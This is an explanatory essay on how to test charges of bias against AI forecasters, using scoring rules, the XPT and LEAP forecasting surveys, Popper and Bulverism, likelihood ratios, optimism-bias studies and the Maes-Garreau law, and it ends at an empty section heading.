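# Turning accusations of bias about AI forecasts into testable predictions

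## Charges of bias and how forecasts are scored

Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be a useful tool that improves slowly, while others expect it to surpass humans at almost everything within a few years and perhaps kill everyone. Nobody can check the long-range forecasts yet, so people often argue about the forecaster instead. A bias charge is a claim that someone's forecast comes from a psychological or social cause rather than from the evidence.

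Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, makes several such charges in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in the newsletter The Batch. Ng argues that some entrepreneurs talk up the dangers of their own technology to "gin up investor interest", and that companies use the same fears to get governments to burden their competitors. Ng also argues that individuals begin with mild warnings, enjoy the attention, make stronger claims, and then feel bound to stay consistent with them. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, makes a related charge in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay in the magazine Palladium. Landau-Taylor compares the fear of AI to earlier fears of overpopulation and nuclear winter, and attributes the conviction that doom is near partly to "subterranean matters of ideology and psychological pressures".

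Sceptics are also accused of bias. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous expert who was torn between thinking that people have overhyped AI and thinking that humanity is in a "delusional, pre-Copernican state", clinging to the notion that intelligence is unique to our species. Q16 PBC, a company that assesses AI capability, wrote in 2026 that the heads of AI companies all have "a clear conflict of interest" on the question of how close superintelligence is. Q16 was recruiting volunteers for its own assessment at the time, so it could face the same charge. Academic researchers make charges of bias too, but in more careful language. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people on both sides of a long debate about threats to humanity may have been "searching for confirmatory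 evidence".

### Two claims in one

An accusation of bias combines a causal claim, that fear, money or vanity produced the forecast, with a claim that the forecast is therefore wrong. People tend to argue for the causal claim and leave the reader to infer the error. But evidence for the causal claim is about the forecaster, such as how anxious they are, who pays them, and whether their forecasts change when they change employers, while showing that the forecast is wrong requires evidence about the events it predicts.

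A reader commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a post about a forecasting tournament, proposed giving every participant a personality test, and guessed that those most worried about AI would score higher on openness and neuroticism. If they did, that would give some support to the claim that personality affects people's forecasts about AI, but we would learn nothing from it about what AI systems will do.

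Landau-Taylor's own history includes an accurate forecast about air war from frightened people and a mistaken one from a calm observer. Between the world wars, some of those who feared that new weapons would end civilisation predicted the indiscriminate bombing of cities. They were right about the bombing, although civilisation survived. Benjamin Franklin, who watched early balloons without such anxiety, hoped that air power might convince sovereigns of the folly of war.

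Proof that a forecaster is biased is a reason to give their forecast less weight, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster would have named the same number whatever the evidence, the number carries no information, and a listener should return to whatever they believed before hearing it. Similarly, if a car dealer would praise any car, his praise is no evidence that a particular car is good or bad.

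A conflict of interest matters more when a forecast relies more on trust. A company head who cites unpublished results is asking for trust, so it is fair to raise one. Someone who publishes an argument asks for much less trust, because readers can check the reasoning. Both critics of AI doom accept this. Landau-Taylor grants that the reasoning behind each prediction needs its own evaluation, and Ng ends a letter about motives by writing that motives are hard to guess and that arguments on the substance matter most.

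### Scoring a forecast

A forecast must be specific before anyone can show that it was wrong. Forecasters therefore assign probabilities to events with deadlines, and question writers decide beforehand what will count as a yes. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives the typical example of whether a certain country will enter a recession in the next year. A question is resolved when people know its answer and can score the forecasts on it.

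Tournament questions are precise, but real situations are messier, according to the same paper. A forecaster who is wrong about next year's test scores may still be right about the century, but nobody can yet score forecasts that far ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for different kinds of forecaster, to help people decide whose distant forecasts to trust.

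A single forecast of 70% is hard to fault because it allows for the event happening or not. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. This check needs many forecasts because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events will still see five or fewer of them happen about 15% of the time. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days are more likely to be wet.

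The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between a forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower is better, with 0 being perfect, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. (Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles all these figures.) Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare because some sets are much easier than others.

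Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they exaggerate and report 100%, their expected score is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse because lower is better. Any other exaggeration also worsens their expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

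But squaring an error also removes its direction, and most bias charges are about direction. Critics accuse sceptics of expecting too little of AI and enthusiasts of expecting too much. Signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, preserves the direction. In a hypothetical example, three people forecast whether AI will pass each of ten tests by the end of the year, and it passes five.

| Forecaster | Chance given to each test AI passes | Chance given to each test AI fails | Brier score | Average signed error |
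|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 65% | 5% | 0.0625 | −0.15 |
| Middle | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Enthusiast | 95% | 35% | 0.0625 | +0.15 |

The Brier scores are good, and identical. Yet the sceptic's numbers imply three and a half passes out of ten and the enthusiast's imply six and a half. Anyone looking only at the score column would conclude that neither of them leans. (The middle forecaster does not lean but is not well calibrated either, since everything they put at 75% happened. They were too timid in both directions.)

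Averaging forecast errors across subjects can also hide bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews a 2022 tournament in which participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, errors that partly cancel when averaged together.

The sign of the error on a single yes-or-no question cannot show whether a forecaster leans one way, because the error cannot be positive if the event happens or negative if it does not. Only the average error over many questions can show a lean. For forecasts of dates, the sign has the opposite meaning. Someone who expects a milestone in 2035 and sees it in 2030 has an error of plus five years, and has underestimated progress.

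A clear lean in one direction does not by itself show bias. If events would also have surprised an imagined forecaster who had the same information and updated correctly, the lean is due to surprising events. This is a serious problem with AI questions in particular, because their results tend to move together. One unexpectedly good year for AI can push the results on ten tests upward at once, so what looks like ten mistakes in the same direction may be closer to one independent mistake.

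### Revisions and reactions

Scored forecasts are the most direct evidence of whether someone erred, but they offer little evidence of why. Two other kinds of record help with the cause. One is the revision, a change in one forecaster's answer to the same question between two dates. If Ng is right that attention and the wish to be consistent drive the worried, their estimates should creep upward over the years and seldom come down. Comparing this year's average with last year's would not test this, because different people may have answered.

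The remaining kind of record is of how a forecaster reacted to new evidence, and it includes both what they learned and how much they changed their forecast. Such a record is more useful if the forecaster said beforehand how they would react, since almost anyone can explain afterwards why they expected the news. The Forecasting Research Institute attempted this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a project with 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI. Participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change each side's forecast.

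### The XPT and LEAP

Much of the usable data comes from two projects of that institute. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June through October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on particular threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and their records cover horizons of about two years or less.

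Two published accounts, both written with the institute, disagree on how the 169 participants were split. Bridget Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and Rose Hadshar gives the reverse. But the table of forecasts in Hadshar's post has answers from 88 superforecasters, so Williams must be right. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. After that, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members argued again and resubmitted their forecasts. Teams also wrote up the strongest case for their median forecast and the arguments for higher and lower ones.

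The questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate, and some covered broader matters such as space colonies and how happy Americans will be. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, or cut the population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also forecast nearer-term developments, such as scores on standard tests of language models and the year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work) exists, presumably because there is no agreed way to measure it. *The Returns to Science* counts 59 questions and the institute counts 172, probably because the institute counts each date separately. When the institute reviewed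 them, 38 of the 172 had resolved.

The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, to be awarded once those dates had passed. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and the closest predictions score highest. It is unknown whether people who do well at this also forecast the distant future more accurately.

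Two differences between the experts and superforecasters in the XPT matter for any charge of bias based on it. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in parts of that movement. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The groups therefore differed in social circle and persistence as well as expertise, and any of these could explain a gap between their forecasts. Participants could not update their forecasts after 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

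In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey. Over its first three waves, Murphy and colleagues collected answers from 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the invited experts but 28% of those who responded, while the share from leading AI labs fell from 18% to 8%. The researchers weight the answers to correct these proportions, but they cannot tell from the weighted answers whether the lab employees who declined think like those who accepted.

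Roughly once a month, panelists answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. For some questions, panelists give a probability, such as the chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by a given date. For others, such as the best score AI will have reached on a hard mathematics test, they give a middle value, a low value with a one-in-four chance that the truth is below it, and a high value with a one-in-four chance that the truth is above it. If a panelist is well calibrated, about half of all outcomes should fall between the low and high values. A future vote of the panel will resolve a few questions, including whether progress by 2030 will have been slow, moderate or rapid. These questions measure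 what experts will say about AI, which may differ from what AI has done.

The early waves covered general progress, science, and the adoption of AI in daily life. Wave 9, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding. Wave 10 ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered possible benefits, such as longer lives and faster economic growth. It collected separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Wave 8, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), may be the most useful for studying bias because it was the first to repeat a question from the summer of 2025, which gave LEAP its first record of revisions.

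## Why an accusation that fits every outcome is not evidence

Forecasting records can test an accusation of bias only if some possible records would count against it. Many accusations don't meet this condition, and people rarely notice because an explanation that covers every case feels strong. The philosopher Karl Popper encountered this problem in Vienna in 1919, among admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler.

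### Popper and the drowning child

Adler explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), Popper recalls telling him about a child whose case did not seem to fit this theory. Adler easily explained it by inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience.

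Popper then imagines two men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other dies trying to save a child. An Adlerian can explain that both men felt inferior, so the murderer needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the rescuer that he dared to attempt the rescue. A Freudian can explain that the murderer suffered from repression while the rescuer had achieved sublimation, meaning that he had turned a forbidden impulse into something admirable. Popper could not think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to explain. He came to consider this the theories' main weakness, though their admirers considered it the best argument for them.

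He contrasts them with Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition had just found the shift. If the stars had appeared where everyone before Einstein would have expected them, the theory would have been refuted.

When people disagreed with them, Marxists could also blame class interest, and Freudians could blame repressions that still needed treatment. These were accusations of bias, and the only evidence for them was the disagreement itself.

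It is easy to build a charge like this about AI. Suppose a critic thinks that a researcher predicts catastrophe because she craves attention. If she raises her estimate of the danger, she is escalating to keep her audience. If she lowers it, she is making news with a change of heart, and if she leaves it alone, she is protecting her reputation for consistency. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but the critic has learned nothing about her from what she did, since he had an explanation ready for anything. (Financial incentives can likewise explain both a company head who calls AI dangerous and one who calls it safe, and some critics make Popper's complaint about theories of AI doom themselves.)

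Popper accepted that Freud and Adler might be right. He thought much of what they said was important and might one day become testable. Likewise, the researcher may crave attention, but her critic needs evidence of that other than her forecasts.

### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

The novelist and essayist C. S. Lewis found the habit of explaining an opponent's error before demonstrating it so common that he named it "Bulverism". Futility Closet (2023) reprints the passage in which he complains that the modern method is to assume that a man is wrong and then distract him by explaining "how he became so silly". Lewis's example is someone who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. You can find out whether he is right only by working through the sum yourself, not by studying his wishes. If you find a mistake, you may then look for its psychological cause.

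The underlying error is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream is a poor reason to believe benzene has that structure, but chemists have much better reasons to believe it.

Lewis's advice is hard to follow for long-range AI forecasts, because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2050. The nearest available substitute is the forecaster's accuracy on questions that have already resolved.

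A good reply to Lewis is that the origin of a belief sometimes does matter. The philosopher Roger White begins *You just believe that because* (2010) with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy. He believes it because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. So "you just believe that because..." is only damaging if what follows is unconnected with the truth of the belief. Lewis made a similar distinction. According to a passage that a reader quotes under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), a Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons".

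If the cause of a belief really is unconnected with its truth, learning about that cause should lower our trust in the belief, even if we have not found a mistake. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses several such cases in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015). In one, a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet calculates how much fuel remains. She knows that thin air at this height often impairs people's reasoning while they still feel lucid. She should trust her figure less, although she can find nothing wrong with the arithmetic. She has learned that she needs an oxygen detector or someone on the ground to redo the calculation, but not that she is short of fuel.

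Another of Ballantyne's cases, borrowed from the philosopher David Christensen, is about a school music contest. You think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion, because you would expect a father to be biased whatever you thought of the performances. Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students, you can no longer assume he is biased. An accuser therefore has to show that a biasing influence exists, that it applies to this person, and that nothing known about the person offsets it.

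Many everyday accusations of bias skip all of this. People reason that they are right, so their opponent must be wrong, and that because the opponent is clever and well informed, only bias can explain the mistake. Ballantyne points out that anyone could use this argument to dismiss any opponent, including one who knows far more than they do.

People also seem quicker to accuse someone of bias when they disagree with that person. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who supported it did. Other experiments found that people see much more bias in others than in themselves, partly because they judge others by their behaviour and themselves by introspection, which seldom reveals bias. If people accuse their opponents whether or not the opponents are biased, an accusation alone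 is very weak evidence of bias.

### Likelihood ratios

Popper's standard is too strict for most bias charges. Eddington could have refuted Einstein with one set of photographs, but a bias is a tendency, and a forecaster who tends to forecast too high will sometimes forecast too low. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) notes that a single counterexample cannot settle the matter when feedback is noisy. To be testable, a charge of bias must make some outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be and others less likely, but it does not have to rule any out.

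Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

odds after an observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the charge is true, divided by its probability if the charge is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't change the odds that the charge is true. Suppose that vain people sign their articles 95% of the time, and that everyone else also signs 95% of the time. The ratio is then 1, so a signed article is no evidence of vanity, even though we would expect a vain author to sign.

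The critic who could explain whatever the researcher did as attention-seeking can't count every outcome as evidence. If he thinks attention-seekers raise their estimates as often as other people do, a raised estimate has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't support his accusation. If he thinks they raise their estimates more often, then they must keep or lower them less often, so an estimate that doesn't rise has a ratio below 1 and counts against the accusation.

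If an observation would support an accusation, its absence must count against the accusation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, calls this *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good one, because they said witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. They also counted it as proof if she fled, and if she stayed they said the devil had detained her.

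Spee could see the whole pattern because he heard the confessions of many of the accused. Yudkowsky observes that in any individual case, people would have heard only one branch of the argument. Similarly, people who read AI commentary explaining why someone's forecast has gone up usually don't learn what its author would have written if the forecast had gone down.

The proof is short. Write H for the charge, E for the observation and P for probability. Then

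P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the probability that the charge is true, before anyone sees the outcome. The right side is the average of the two values that probability could take afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. If one of those values is above the starting probability, the other must be below it, because their weighted average equals the starting probability.

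Finding a piece of evidence can change the probability of a charge much more than not finding it. Suppose the charge is that the head of a company exaggerates the power of AI to impress investors, and we give this a probability of 50%. Suppose also that the chance of finding an email in which he admits it is 2% if the charge is true and 0.01% if it is false. Finding the email would raise the probability to 99.5%, but not finding it would only lower it to 49.5%. An accuser can fairly say that the lack of a confession proves little, but not that it proves the man is hiding something.

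### Ten questions about AI progress

Suppose a critic says that forecasters in San Francisco expect too much of AI because nearly everyone they meet works on it. To test this, one of these forecasters answers ten numerical questions, such as what the best AI score on some test will be by the end of the year. For each question, the forecaster gives a number that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. The critic predicts that 80% of these numbers will be too high, compared with 50% for an unbiased forecaster.

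Each overestimate has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each underestimate has one of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the critic starts with a 50% probability that the charge is true, one overestimate raises it to about 62% and one underestimate lowers it to about 29%. Before seeing the outcome, the critic should put the probability of an overestimate at 65%, halfway between 80% and 50%. The weighted average of the two results is 0.65 × 62% + 0.35 × 29%, which equals the original 50%, apart from rounding.

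If the questions are independent, we can multiply their ratios. Eight overestimates and two underestimates give 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9.

| Overestimates out of ten | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the charge, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 7 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 8 | 6.9 | 87% |
| 9 | 27 | 96% |
| 10 | 110 | 99% |

Six overestimates out of ten count against the charge, because the critic predicted eight and six is closer to the five expected from an unbiased forecaster. The critic could instead make a milder charge, that San Franciscans are too high on 60% of questions, but ten questions are far too few to test it. Six overestimates would be only about 1.2 times as likely under that charge as under no bias.

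The initial probability matters too. Someone who gave the charge a 10% chance of being true should raise that to about 43% after eight overestimates, which is a large change but still leaves the charge more likely false than true.

It also matters that the critic named the 80% before seeing the results. Suppose the critic instead waits and picks whichever rate fits best. After eight overestimates out of ten, the critic charges a rate of 80%, and the ratio is 6.9. After two, the critic charges that the forecaster is too high on only 20% of questions, perhaps from overcompensating for the neighbours' enthusiasm, and the ratio is again 6.9. After five, the rate is 50% and the ratio is 1. The ratio never falls below 1, so no result can count against the charge.

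A critic who does not know which way or how far the forecaster leans can say so in advance by treating every rate of overestimates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Eight overestimates then give a ratio of about 2.1, and five give about 0.37. The vague charge gains less support than the precise one when the forecaster errs in one direction, and loses less when the errors balance. This is roughly a numerical version of Popper's view that the more a theory forbids, the better it is.

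All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but results on AI questions tend to move together. Suppose the ten questions form five pairs, and both questions in a pair always turn out the same way. The eight overestimates then count as four and the two underestimates as one, so the ratio falls from 6.9 to 2.6. That moves even odds to 72% instead of 87%.

If all eight overestimates came from one disappointing year for language models, and both underestimates came from a surprise in robotics, there are only two independent results, one on each side. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so a record of eight overestimates in ten is slight evidence against the charge.

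Asking more questions of the same kind hardly improves an estimate of a forecaster's average error. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.3, then by a standard approximation, ten questions provide as much information as about 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as about 3.3. Questions from different years, or about developments with little in common, provide much more.

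### Unbiased people who look biased

The 50% figure for an unbiased forecaster is an assumption. If AI progress is so disappointing one year that even an unbiased forecaster would have guessed too high on eight of ten questions, the San Franciscan's eight overestimates have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Unbiased judgments can look biased even without bad luck. Psychologists have argued for years about whether people are unrealistically optimistic about their own lives, and some of the classic evidence that they are would also appear if everyone were perfectly rational.

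In one traditional method, people rate whether their own risk of some misfortune is above or below average, on a scale from −3 to +3. Researchers infer optimism if the average answer is negative, since a whole group cannot be at below-average risk. Hahn and Harris show why this fails. Suppose a disease strikes 5% of people. One person in ten has a family history of it and a risk of 23%, and the other nine have a risk of 3%. Nine people in ten are therefore correct to say their risk is below average. If they answer −1, because their risk is only a little lower, and the tenth answers +3, the maximum, the average is −0.6. The group looks optimistic even though everyone has answered accurately. Small samples make this worse, because a random group of ten has about a 35% chance of containing nobody with a family history.

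The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues developed a newer method that measures how people react to news. Participants estimate their chance of suffering each of many misfortunes, such as robbery or cancer. They then learn how common each one is among people like them, and estimate their chance again. Participants typically changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, which looks like clear evidence that people believe what they want to believe.

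*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) argues that this pattern is a statistical artifact. Part of the problem is that the original method can classify good news as bad. Suppose a man thinks that his own chance of being robbed is 10% and the average person's is 40%, and he then learns that the average is really 30%. The original method counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than his own 10%. But he has just learned that robbery is rarer than he thought, and if he applies Bayes' rule, his own estimate should fall to about 7%. A researcher using the original method would record that he became more optimistic after bad news.

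Sorting the news correctly doesn't remove the problem. Two women might each know something about themselves that halves their odds of a certain misfortune. The true average risk is 30%, but one believes it is 40% and the other believes it is 20%, so they are equally far off. The first therefore estimates her own risk at 25%, and the second estimates hers at 11.1%. When they learn the true average, both should revise their estimates to 17.6%. The woman with good news then moves 7.4 percentage points and the woman with bad news moves 6.5, even though neither is biased.

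Shah and colleagues simulated rational agents and ran five experiments on people. They found no evidence of optimistic updating in the experiments. They concluded that no robust test for it exists yet, and that the best available option is to run several analyses, each with important weaknesses.

Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017). Two earlier studies had asked participants what they thought the average risk was, so that the researchers could sort the news correctly, and the asymmetry survived. Garrett and Sharot also argued that the simulations relied on unrealistic agents. Almost all of them had private information that lowered their risk, as the two women do. If that information raised their odds instead, bad news would move them more, and if it made no difference, there would be no asymmetry. In Garrett and Sharot's own data from 32 people, private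 information multiplied the odds by 1.12 on average, which is not significantly different from 1. (This is weaker than it looks, because many multipliers below 1 and a few large ones can have an average close to 1.)

But Garrett and Sharot found an artifact of their own. They simulated participants who picked a first estimate at random and then moved it a random part of the way towards the true figure. When most of the events were rare, these random guessers appeared to favour good news about misfortunes in all 1,000 simulated experiments, because a random guess about a rare event is usually too high, which leaves more room to move down than up. When the true figures were spread evenly around the middle of the scale, the false bias appeared only about 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Garrett and Sharot then ran a new study with a balanced list of everyday events and found optimistic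 updating for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

One way to check a test for optimism bias is to use events that nobody hopes for or fears, since a wish cannot distort beliefs about them. If people still react more to one kind of news, the method must be at fault. One team reported such an asymmetry in 2022, and *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failure to replicate it. It remains unclear which side is right about optimism, but both now compare their participants with simulated people who have no bias, and both found that simple tests can report bias where there is none.

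AI forecasters can make the same mistake. Suppose Alice and Bob both think there is a 20% chance that AI can do a certain difficult piece of research, and an AI company then announces that its model has done it. Alice thinks the company would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not, so she raises her estimate to 69%. Bob agrees about the 90% but thinks the company would announce it 75% of the time even if it were not true, so he raises his estimate only to 23%. Bob seems to Alice unable to accept good evidence, while she seems gullible to him. Yet both have followed Bayes' rule, and they disagree only about how far to trust the company.

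A popular explanation of the political divide over climate change is motivated reasoning, in which people reject evidence because it conflicts with what they already believe. In a 2019 review, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that the findings fit equally well with people who are trying to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible. Hahn and Harris similarly report that apparent wishful thinking outside the laboratory often seems to be "an unbiased evaluation of a biased body of evidence". For example, a football fan who watches mostly his own team may overrate it without any wish distorting his judgement.

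Bob may still be badly wrong about the company, and someone could check by counting how many of its past announcements held up. To show that he was wrong because he dislikes the thought of powerful AI, they would also need to know whether he is equally suspicious of announcements he would welcome.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of an accusation of bias needs a named cause, a direction of error, a comparison group, a fixed date, and a result that would count against the accusation.

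An accusation of bias has to name a cause that an investigator can measure without looking at the forecast. If the claim is that people in San Francisco are in a bubble, the investigator could measure the share of their friends who work in the AI industry, or find out when they moved there. Their high expectations for AI can't be the only sign of the bubble. The moving date is especially useful because the investigator can compare the same person's forecasts before and after the move. If people were just as enthusiastic before they moved, living there isn't the reason for their enthusiasm.

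An accusation of bias must predict a direction that follows from the alleged cause. Living among AI enthusiasts, for example, should push forecasts up. An accuser who thinks it might also push them down, through contrarianism or fatigue, has to say beforehand who will react in which way. Hahn and Harris describe a similar problem in research on optimism. People tend to be optimistic about rare misfortunes but pessimistic about common ones, and some researchers kept the idea of a general optimism bias by treating rarity as a condition that determines whether the bias appears. Hahn and Harris reply that "optimism bias" is a strange name if people are pessimistic about half of all possible events. They accept such conditions if a theory predicts them in advance, but if researchers add enough exceptions afterwards, no result could count against a bias.

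A comparison group stands in for an unbiased forecaster, whom nobody can observe directly. Ideally, its members have the same information and skill as the accused forecasters but lack the supposed cause of the bias. If AI has a slow year, their forecasts will be too high as well, and the charge then depends on whether the San Franciscans' forecasts were even higher. The comparison removes much of the problem of correlated questions, because a shock that affects both groups' errors equally cancels out of the difference. But the comparison group may have its own biases. If San Franciscans expect more progress than Chicagoans, the San Franciscans may be too excited or the Chicagoans too dismissive, and only the outcomes can show which. Real groups also tend to differ in several ways at once, as the experts and superforecasters in the XPT did.

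Without a fixed date for checking a forecast, an accuser can usually find a year that supports the accusation, since a forecast that looks too high in 2027 may look too low in 2029. A fixed date also keeps the accused from excusing every failed forecast as merely early.

Finally, the critic has to say what result would count against the charge, and how strongly. Popper wanted psychoanalysts to agree beforehand on which observations would refute their theory, and doubted that they had ever discussed it. For the San Francisco charge, the critic might predict that locals' forecasts will be too high on 80% of a list of questions that resolve by the end of 2027, and that forecasts by people elsewhere with similar jobs will be too high on 50%. If both groups' forecasts are too high on about 60%, the critic was wrong about the neighbours' influence. The critic should commit to that conclusion before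 2027, because once the results are in it will be much easier to think of a reason why that year did not count.

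## The charge that forecasters date AI within their own lifetimes

AI enthusiasts are often accused of expecting the technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Anyone can test this accusation with little more than the enthusiasts' dates of birth.

In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a technology and art conference in Linz, Austria. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, her former postdoctoral supervisor, attended and later described it in a passage that Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted mind uploading, the copying of a person's consciousness into a computer. She plotted the dates they predicted and the dates they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, uploading was predicted to arrive "just in the nick of time" for every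 one of them, in the year they would turn seventy.

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, turned this into a general law in 2007 and named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, who wrote *Radical Evolution*. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall on or before that date. The alleged motive is that people want to believe they will escape death.

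The original evidence is thin. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, notes on its page *The Maes-Garreau Law* that by Kelly's account nobody kept Maes's data. Kelly also collected a small set of predictions of the singularity, a hypothetical moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition. AI Impacts thinks these support only the much weaker claim that many people expect such things within their lifetimes. Kelly's list also gave a single date, 2070, for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had elsewhere put the wait at anywhere from 5 to 500 years.

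### What the law predicts

Under the strong form of the law, people name a date shortly before they expect to die. If everyone expects to live to 80, a 30-year-old should predict AI in about 50 years and a 60-year-old in about 20, so each extra year of age should shorten the forecast by a year. Unbiased forecasters with the same information would name the same date whatever their ages.

The test has to compare different people answering at about the same time. If someone predicts AI in 2045 when they are 40, and still predicts 2045 when they are 50, their predicted wait has shrunk by ten years while they aged ten years. The law predicts this, but it would also happen if they simply hadn't changed their mind.

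In its weak form, the law is only that most people expect AI to arrive before they die. This is a poor test of wishful thinking because young people have many years left. If one person of each age from 30 to 70 predicted AI in 20 years without considering their own death, most of them would still be predicting it within their lifetimes.

| Age | Forecast under the strong law | Forecast in the imagined group | When AI would come in the group's forecast |
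|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 years | 20 years | 30 years before expected death |
| 45 | 35 years | 20 years | 15 years before expected death |
| 60 | 20 years | 20 years | In the year of expected death |
| 70 | 10 years | 20 years | 10 years after expected death |

In this group, 31 of the 41 people, or 76%, expect AI within their lifetimes. Even if wishful forecasters made this prediction 95% of the time, each such forecast would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. Older people's forecasts are much more informative, since a 70-year-old who wants to be saved has to predict AI within ten years.

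The strong law also needs a comparison. Eleven members of the group, or 27%, are between 55 and 65, so their forecasts happen to fall within five years of their expected deaths. A researcher would need to find a share clearly above 27% to have evidence of wishful thinking.

### Testing it on real predictions

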